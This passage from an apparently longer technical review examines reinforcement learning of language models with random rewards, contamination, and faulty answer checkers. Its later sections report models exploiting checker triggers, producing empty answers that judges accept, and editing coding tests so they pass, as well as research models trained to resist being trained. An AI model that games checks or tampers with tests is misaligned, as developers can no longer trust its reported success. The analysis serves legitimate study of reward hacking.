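A well-formatted response therefore earns 1.75 in total at a quarter of the limit, 2 at half and 0 at the full limit. A badly formatted one can't earn more than 0.

The table gives the average of the scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another competition set.

| Starting model | Before | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
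|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Xin and colleagues say that rewarding format and length together achieves more than 90% of what correct rewards achieve, but they compare final scores, which include what the model could do before training. If we compare gains instead, the figure is 78% for the 72B model, 85% for OctoThinker and 88% for Mathstral. Rewarding format alone gave 91% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral.

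The differences between models fit the idea that a format reward helps most when a model can already solve problems but doesn't present its answers well. DeepSeek-Math, the clearest case, solved 1% of MATH-500 with the Qwen template before training and 27% after format-only training, slightly more than after training on correct answers. OctoThinker is a Llama model with extra mid-training on mathematics, so its results don't show that ordinary Llama models would respond the same way.

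For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only run kept up with the correct-answer run for about 15 steps, which brought roughly 85% of the total improvement, and then levelled off. The format-and-length run's small final lead is less convincing because two AIME problems account for over half of it. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one moves the three-test average by more than a point.

### Clipping

Unlike format rewards, random rewards don't favour any kind of response, yet studies have reported gains from training with them. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for these gains and consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

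The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes the gains to clipping, the rule GRPO uses to limit how far one update can move the model. The rule compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it. With the common limit of 20%, a token gets no further push once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative.

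When rewards are coin flips, upward and downward pushes cancel on average until a token crosses one of these limits. After that, only pushes back towards the old probability have any effect. A token with a probability of 0.01 crosses the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can cross the lower limit, at 0.72, but not the upper one, which would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore pull a likely token back up after a fall, but it can't pull it back down after a rise. Over many steps, this could make common habits, such as reasoning in code, even more common.

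*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) formalises this bias and argues that it is too small to explain the gains. Gains in runs without active clipping are further evidence against that explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints on generated arithmetic problems with fair coin flips as rewards. In one set of experiments, no token crossed a clipping limit, but 5 of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, and the best went from 16.0% to 85.5%. None of 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much, though a much larger preliminary search had found almost no difference between the two group sizes.

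Xin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping, and it still reached an average of 55.0. This is weaker evidence that clipping is unnecessary, because their reward for format and length could guide training on its own. Clipping may affect how often random rewards help or how stable the gains are, but the gains don't require it.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the tests. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often the model reproduced the rest word for word:

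| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the problem correctly and solved it. A success rate this high strongly suggests that the model had trained on the problems.

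Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions so that it couldn't rely on memorised answers. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which give a 1 to any incorrect response, quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains.

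The experiment supports the first part better than the second. Evaluating long expressions is a different skill from solving competition problems, so a model could be strong at one and gain nothing on the other. The inverted reward also differs from the incorrect-answer reward in Shao and colleagues' study. A response with no readable answer isn't correct, so it presumably received an inverted reward of 1, but it could never earn the incorrect-answer reward, which required matching a wrong label. The inverted reward may therefore have trained the model to stop answering.

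*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model. According to Mao and colleagues, it intervenes on individual neurons and activations, and concludes that middle layers retrieve stored answers. It also finds smaller gains on LiveMathBench, where Qwen shows no sign of memorisation, and tentatively attributes these to format or unused ability.

Contamination probably makes the MATH-500 gains much larger, but random rewards can also help on new problems. In Mao and colleagues' main experiments, some OLMo 2 runs gained 50 points or more on problems generated from templates. OLMo 2's mid-training included similar school arithmetic, but the models can hardly have memorised the answers to these problems.

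### Stronger models and familiar tasks

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If a model is right 80% of the time, a fifth of the random rewards go to wrong answers, compared with four-fifths if it is right 20% of the time. But counting these mistakes isn't enough to support the argument, because a reward decided by a fair coin flip is also withheld from half of the right answers, and a stronger model has more of those. In total, half of all responses get the wrong reward, however good the model is. Less damage also wouldn't explain why random rewards improve a model.

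Another possibility is that the training questions have to match the model's strengths. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Clay and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-Math random rewards on two kinds of prompts. The model improved at mathematics after training on mathematics questions, but after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. These results fit that explanation, but a simpler one is that updates on one kind of prompt mostly affect the model's responses to similar prompts.

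### How random updates can raise a score

When a fair coin decides whether each response gets a reward of 0 or 1, any set of rewards is as likely as the same set with every 0 and 1 swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average policy gradient is zero, as Mao and colleagues prove. The individual updates aren't zero, so the model drifts at random, and how far it drifts in each direction depends on the model and the prompts.

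Random drift can raise the average score if a useful habit is rare. Suppose a model works in steps in 10% of its responses, and gets 80% of those right and none of the others. Its accuracy is 8%. If training moves the logit for this habit up or down by 2 with equal chance, the habit's frequency becomes either 45% or 1.5%, and average accuracy rises to about 19%. Half the runs improve a lot, while the others can lose at most 8 points. If the model had started with the habit in 90% of its responses, the same drift would have lowered average accuracy from 72% to 61%.

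This toy model has one habit and leaves out damage to a language model's other abilities. But it predicts the kind of result Mao and colleagues found in their experiments, with a few very good runs among many poor ones.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training to examine a model. They define the reachability of a checkpoint θ₀ as

Reach(θ₀) = sup E[J(A(θ₀))],

where A is a training procedure from an agreed set, A(θ₀) is the model it produces within a fixed budget, and J is that model's score. The expectation is over the randomness in training, and the supremum picks the best procedure. If a procedure gives 90% in one run out of eight and 10% in the others, its expected score is 20%, so it shows only that reachability is at least 20%.

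Each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B was trained in four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones. Each run lasted 500 steps, with groups of four, and the resulting models were tested on 200 held-out problems. The table shows final accuracy, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.9% (0–2) | 1.0% (0–2) |
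| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion) | 2.5% | 82.0% (61.5–90.5) | 6.8% (2–13) |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% (98.5–100) | 40.3% (2.5–77.5) |
| End of mid-training (50 billion) | 20.5% | 99.4% (99–100) | 13.8% (0–23.5) |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. A *dormant* checkpoint improves with neither correct rewards nor rewards unrelated to correctness, a *receptive* one improves only with correct rewards, and an *autodidactic* (self-taught) one improves with both.

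The difference between the first two stages is large and consistent, but the third is much less stable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all 12 is about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. Mid-training mainly made large gains possible. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% but ended below it. Most random-reward runs don't end with a large gain, which may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in OLMo 2.

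A model's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to how much training will improve it. The model scored 3.5% at both of two pretraining checkpoints, after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. Training with correct rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint to 5.3% on average and the later one to 31.1%. (The paper's summary gives the best runs, 8.5% and 55%.) The later checkpoint was a better starting point, but greedy decoding may have hidden the difference, which could have appeared in sampled answers without any training.

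The stage also depends on the task. Mao and colleagues made up facts about people and cities and asked where someone lived, with four cities to choose from. The 462-billion-token checkpoint scored 3%, below the 25% expected from naming a city at random, so it must often have failed to give a readable city. Training with correct rewards raised the score to about 97%. With random rewards, two of eight runs ended at 25% and 26%, about what a model would score if it had learned to name a city but not which one.

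### The same responses for two learners

If random rewards help because a model already gives good responses, two models that train on the same responses should improve similarly. Mao and colleagues tested this with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and both then trained on each set with identical coin-flip rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times.

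After answering the question, the first checkpoint tended to write another question and continue until it reached the token limit. The extractor could then take a number from that new question, so the usual score was often wrong for this checkpoint. The last column therefore scores only the text before any new question.

| Responses from | Learner | Usual score | Before a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
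| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

The mid-training learner gained more on average from both sets of responses, and one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The responses alone therefore can't explain the outcome. The statistical evidence is modest, though. Only one of six planned tests was significant after correction, and it showed that the mid-training learner changed more, not that it improved more.

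In the last column, by contrast, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining was the better of the two at first, and random rewards made it worse. Its original score of 2.5% was low mostly because it failed to stop after its first answer. Learning to stop there could also have produced about 39 of the 79.5 points it gained from correct rewards in the main experiment. Whether a base model stops after answering is part of how it handles a request, and here it changes the score substantially even though the arithmetic is the same.

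### Random tokens in place of questions

Mao and colleagues also changed the training questions. They started from the model at the end of mid-training, when it scored 20.5%. Most versions kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the labels "Question" and "Answer". One replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. The tests always used real problems with the original instruction.

| Training prompt | Runs | Mean | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
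|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions without numbers | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens, instruction kept | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, the best run on random tokens rose to 68.5%, but the mean fell by 3 points. Without it, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Half of the runs with the instruction rose or fell by more than 10 points, and none of the runs without it did. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but this difference could be due to chance.

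Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the instruction brings out behaviour that training can act on. The updates may instead have changed how the model responded to that particular instruction, which was part of every test question. Training on random tokens alone changed the weights by a similar amount, but perhaps in ways that rarely mattered on the test. Either way, training without real problems or correct rewards can change how a model answers real problems.

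The same test on Qwen2.5-7B used eight runs per condition. With the instruction, scores started at about 44% and ended between 0% and 91.5%, with a mean of 50.8%. Without it, they stayed between 43% and 51%. For Llama-3.1-8B, one run with the instruction rose from 25.5% to 64%, but the mean fell to 16.6%. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains outside the Qwen family.

### Right answers without the requested format

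The successful random-reward runs didn't teach the models the requested format. The instruction was to put the final answer on its own line after four hash signs, but answers elsewhere also counted towards the main scores. When Mao and colleagues required the exact format, all 15 of the mid-training runs that had ended at 50% or higher fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. The model that reached 86.5% after training on unrelated questions never used the hash signs. When asked for the change from $84 after buying three $8 items, it calculated the total, subtracted it and gave the answer, $60, in a sentence.

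After training on the shared responses, the early mid-training checkpoint also used an answer marker less often, in about half of its answers instead of 93.5%, while its accuracy rose. The way it used the marker may have interfered with the arithmetic, for example by making it give a number too early, but the available outputs aren't enough to confirm this. Still, these gains clearly differ from those Xin and colleagues got with a format reward, where training made the required form more common.

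The way a model answers before training can matter a great deal under random rewards, but the change that helps may differ between models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it may be more use of code, recovery from a poor template, better recall of memorised problems, or some combination. Separating these explanations would take many runs on new problems, with and without the template, all scored by one extractor that can find answers anywhere in the output.

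Training with random rewards is also an inefficient way to find out what a checkpoint can do. If none of eight runs shows a large gain, the 95% interval for the probability that a run will show one still extends to 37%. Scoring only the text before a new question in the output raised measured accuracy by 39 points at the end of pretraining, with no further training.

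## Answer checkers with errors the model can trigger

If its mistakes follow a pattern, an answer checker that is usually right can do more damage than a coin-flip reward, which doesn't favour any kind of response. For example, if the checker accepts every response that contains a particular word, training can teach the model to write that word instead of solving the problem.

### What makes an error exploitable

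Suppose the checker for "What is 17 × 6?" accepts any response that begins with "Certainly". A wrong answer that begins this way earns as much reward as a right one. This flaw affects training only if the model sometimes starts with "Certainly" and those responses earn more than its average response. If the model is nearly always right, its average reward is already close to the maximum, so the flaw has little effect.

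Gupta and Joshi call a wrong acceptance exploitable when the model can produce the text that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it, so the same error can be exploitable by one model but not by another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained several models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python". Qwen3-1.7B-Base almost completely stopped solving the problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, never wrote the word during training and learned about as well as with a correct checker.

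### Random and systematic errors

A checker can wrongly accept an incorrect answer or wrongly reject a correct one. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the probabilities of these two errors. If the errors are random, they depend only on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.7 more on average than wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. If both rates are 50%, the difference is zero and the checker can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

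Models can often tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, which the formula doesn't predict.

A checker's systematic errors depend on something in the question or response, such as a keyword or a type of notation. A model can learn to trigger or avoid them, so their rate can change during training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses 64 problems and a checker that accepts exactly one wrong answer to each. It varies how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer without changing the error rate. This sharing can let one habit earn rewards on many problems. The paper recommends checking whether a model already gives the accepted wrong answers across different prompts.

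Some systematic errors have little effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studies programming problems whose tests accept some incorrect programs. It reports that these errors inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on held-out problems or become more common over 800 training steps.

### Choosing the trigger

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check them exactly. They could therefore add an error to the checker and still measure the model's true accuracy. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with four responses per question. This table shows accuracy on new questions with a single attempt (pass@1):

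| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

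Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo also ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The "Certainly" trigger produced a plateau. The models put the word at the start of solutions that were otherwise mostly sound. Once every response in a group contains the word, the group provides no training signal.

Qwen could still do the sums despite the plateau. With 16 attempts per question, it solved 90.0% after training with the "Certainly" trigger and 91.0% after training with a correct checker. Training had stopped before it made right answers reliable. After training with the "python" trigger, Qwen solved only 4.0% with 16 attempts.

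With that trigger, the models learned to write Python code and, because they couldn't run it, invent the output. This replaced the working that would have led to the right answer. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on competition problems when it reasoned in code, so the effect of a trigger depends on whether the habit that comes with it helps on the task.

### Frequency and conditional advantage

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculated each response's advantage from whether its answer was truly correct, then averaged over the responses that contained the trigger:

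C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ.

Here Sₜ is the set of sampled responses containing trigger t, and A\* is the advantage under a correct checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same questions.

The team then chose about 60 short phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the base model's responses. They trained OLMo once with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the results were:

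| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When the trigger was "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. Base models often fail this way, and here the checker rewarded it.

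"Let me verify" did little harm even though the checker accepted every response that contained it, and the trained model gave correct answers without using the phrase. Correct answers also earned the full reward and were nearly three times as common as the phrase at the start, so they received a larger softmax gradient.

Gupta and Joshi's rule that the damage follows a trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency is only a rough guide. The products for the four phrases are about 0.033, 0.011, −0.017 and −0.008, and accuracy doesn't rise or fall consistently with them. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't claim that their product gives the loss. The product also differs from the softmax gradient, because the gradient uses the reward the model receives, while conditional advantage uses the correct reward.

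The distinction matters for triggers that don't always work. When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, the model didn't exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that advantage doesn't depend on how often the checker makes the mistake.

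The average reward gives a simpler explanation. At 50%, a wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.5 on average. The average response earns less than this at the start, when the model is right about a fifth of the time, but more once the model solves over half of the sums. At 80%, honest answers take longer to become the better choice.

A lower error rate doesn't always make a checker safer, though. In another experiment, one version of the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, and another only if they were too low. Each version accepted half the range of wrong answers that the two-sided version did, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided error may push the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

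Using a correct checker on every tenth step largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Familiar styles as triggers

If a checker wrongly accepts an answer style the model has already practised, the model can start earning rewards from the error immediately. For example, when Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any response within a certain range of lengths, most ranges were hard to exploit. Ranges around 300 did the most harm, and responses reached about the same average length when the model trained with a correct checker.

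Frequency alone doesn't determine which error a model exploits, though, because a common style earns little if the checker rarely accepts it.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define a pattern's exposure as the probability that the starting model writes it multiplied by the probability that the judge wrongly accepts it. The judge is a language model that compares each response with the reference answer. The researchers studied 14 kinds of response that contained no solution, such as a single symbol or a bare claim that the answer was correct.

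Only 19 of the 174,760 responses sampled from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, belonged to any of the 14 kinds. The model exploited none of them in three training runs without special preparation, so the team added examples to a short round of fine-tuning, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data. Training also depends on sampling when developers want the behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that research models trained to avoid sampling a behaviour could resist being trained towards it.

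After this preparation, the model exploited an error in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but this was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. In two further runs, one empty claim initially appeared in about 2.1% of the model's responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The judge accepted another claim 90% of the time, but that claim appeared in at most 0.6% of responses. The model exploited the more common claim first in both runs.

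Exposure doesn't predict which pattern will dominate later. As the first pattern spreads, the average reward rises, and another pattern that the judge accepts even more often can overtake it, as happened in several runs. In coding tasks, where a model may also be able to tamper with the tests, *SimHack* (2026) finds that reward hacking doesn't necessarily take over sooner when its initial rate is higher.

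### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges can recognise correct answers that rule-based checkers would miss, but they can also accept obvious failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two kinds of checker on 500 MATH problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none, while the language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

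When a checker accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce almost nothing else. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted common reasoning openers. After training against this judge, the model produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measured how consistently this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO against a 30B judge, using ten random seeds for each problem set. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. Five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K collapsed. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty.

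The judge and settings were the same within each set of ten runs, so chance helped determine which runs collapsed. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject such responses, none of the 20 runs collapsed. With another judge, all five runs collapsed for a different reason. When a solution stopped before giving an answer, the judge made one up and accepted it.

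A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't reveal these problems either. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against two related judges. On hard problems, the models exploited the 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs and the 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted certain empty responses much more often.

### Right answers in the wrong form

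Rule-based checkers more often make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. One of the 52 wrong rejections above was a decimal rejected because the answer key gave the equivalent fraction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives similar cases in which a unit such as "hours" causes the rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors without a human judge. The method rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning and tests whether the checker still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites.

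When a checker rejects correct answers, it trains the model towards whatever form the checker accepts. The model's score can then rise without any improvement in mathematics, as it can when a model learns to use the box.

Egashira and colleagues found that models can adapt to a checker that rejects every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly than with a correct checker. They could adapt because they sometimes produced acceptable responses at the start of training. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

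When the checker rejected only answers that used a common mathematical notation, final accuracy was almost the same as with a correct checker. Ordinary wrong rejections can still lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a run with a rule-based checker reached 51.8% and a run with the wrong rejections repaired reached 54.5%.

### Does better formatting make a model easier to exploit?

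A model that reliably follows the checker's format might seem more likely to discover its flaws. In the toy model, this depends on which responses the checker wrongly accepts. Suppose half of a model's readable answers are right. The table compares a checker that accepts a tenth of the readable wrong answers with one that accepts a fifth of the unreadable responses:

| Format competence | Honest reward | False reward from readable wrong answers | False reward from unreadable responses |
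|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 45% | 4.5% | 2% |

With the first flaw, better formatting makes both honest and false rewards nine times as common, so their ratio doesn't change. With the second, it makes false rewards much rarer. Being good at formatting is a disadvantage mainly when the trigger is part of the format the model has practised.

The softmax gradient also suggests that honest success can protect a model, because it raises the average reward that a false answer has to beat. Lyu and colleagues express this with a second score,

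p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where p is how often the model writes a pattern, a is how often the judge accepts it, and q is how often the judge accepts the model's responses in general. If a is 61%, the score is positive when q is 21% and negative when q is 64%. In their experiments, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones. The model exploited errors only on the hard problems. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

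Experiments with more capable models have given mixed results:

- Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ignored the "python" trigger but reached a much lower plateau than the base models with "Certainly". When the checker accepted approximate answers, its accuracy collapsed unless the tolerance was extremely small.
- Li and colleagues replaced their 0.5B model with a 7B one. Three runs on MATH had 96, 164 and 191 wrong acceptances, compared with an average of 655 for the smaller model. But the smaller model's median was only 168, according to Gupta and Joshi, so a few very bad runs account for much of the difference.
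- *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable models exploited a badly specified reward more.

In each of these comparisons, the models differ in more than format competence. The instruction-tuned model differs from the base models in its whole training history, and the 7B model is also better at mathematics.

The training reward alone can't show whether correctness is rising or falling, because it counts correct answers together with false ones that the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) starts training with false answers making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accepted responses. Correctness falls only later, when the model gets more responses accepted at the expense of correctness. The paper also shows that the same record of rewards can fit very different changes in correctness, so developers need a separate, more reliable check on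 some of the responses.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from training without a faulty checker. They trained a model to search the web for factual questions and use Python for mathematics. In some runs, every factual question carried a label that suggested a web source. The model then searched unnecessarily when the same label appeared on a mathematics problem, and on GSM8K the label increased its search calls by 39 percentage points. In other runs, the mathematics problems carried labels that suggested code instead, and these labels had little effect on the model's use of Python for factual questions.

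During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only when the model has learned to use the tool well. Another explanation is that training links a label to a behaviour only while reinforcing that behaviour. Competence alone wasn't enough, because labels suggesting code increased searches by at most 3.5 points when the team put them on the factual questions.

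## Coding environments in which the model can cheat the tests

In many coding tasks the model can edit files, which may include the tests that decide its reward. It can then earn the reward by weakening the tests or changing the problem. Researchers can easily count this kind of reward hacking by running a second, protected check on the same answer.

### Countdown with two files

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, turned the Countdown number game into a small programming task. The model receives two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds a function that checks the answer. The model must return both files with its answer filled in, and the team scores the result in two ways:

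- The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes.
- The true reward is 1 if the answer reaches the original target and uses each original number exactly once.

A response counts as cheating if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Training used the proxy reward and a basic format reward but not the true reward, which was only for measurement.

For training to reinforce cheating, four conditions have to hold:

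- The model understands the task interface well enough to return two valid files.
- It knows an exploit, or can work one out.
- It is inclined to use the exploit.
- The exploit earns more than the model's other responses do on average.

Suppose a model returns valid files 90% of the time, can find a working exploit for half of the problems, and uses it 2% of the time when it can. Then about 0.9% of its responses are successful cheats, and about 7% of groups of eight responses contain at least one.

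A stronger instruction-following prior makes the model more likely to return valid files, but it could make the model either more or less inclined to cheat. The prompt tells the model to return edited versions of both files and says that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. The prompt doesn't forbid changing the test, so the model could read the request as "solve the puzzle" and leave the test alone, or read it as "make the test pass" and possibly edit the test.

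### Eight models trained directly

Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO to eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task, although the same exploits would have earned them the reward.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the others in its group, which affects where cheating gets reinforced. Leaving the format reward aside, a cheat gets the same reward as a correct solution, so GRPO doesn't reinforce it when all the other responses in the group are correct. It reinforces cheating most on problems that the model can't solve. In both models that learned to cheat, cheating rose sharply as the true reward levelled off.

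### About 190 cheating examples

The team then fine-tuned the models, before reinforcement learning, on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As developers commonly do, the team kept only solutions that passed the returned test. This filter removes honest failures but keeps successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the final data, or roughly 190 examples.

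After this fine-tuning, the models' cheating rate was still close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both of which had resisted before, and their true reward fell. The rate stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

Fine-tuning also gave the models thousands of honest solutions and practice with the format, so the team ran a control with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. This shows that the cheating examples caused this model's cheating during reinforcement learning.

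The timing of o4-mini's cheating may explain why so few examples were enough. If the fine-tuned models learned to cheat when stuck, they would have cheated mostly on hard problems, where few honest responses earn a reward. The average cheating rate can be near zero even when the rate on those problems is much higher.

### More cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had resisted cheating only because they had seen too few examples of it. They built datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. The table shows roughly where the cheating rate settled during reinforcement learning.

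| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Cheating also rose most slowly with 5%, including in Llama-3.2-3B, where the final rate was about the same.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating examples causes the difference. But the dataset's size was fixed, so as the share rose from 5% to 10% to 20%, the number of cheating examples also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400. A comparison with the larger dataset supports their conclusion better. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% after 100 among 2,000. The larger dataset had about eight times as many honest solutions, though, and these may have protected the model.

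The results for Qwen2.5-3B are another hint that honest examples help. It cheated in about 60% of its responses after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% after fine-tuning on the data with 5% cheats. A model that can solve more of the problems has less to gain from cheating.

### Changing the problem or changing the test

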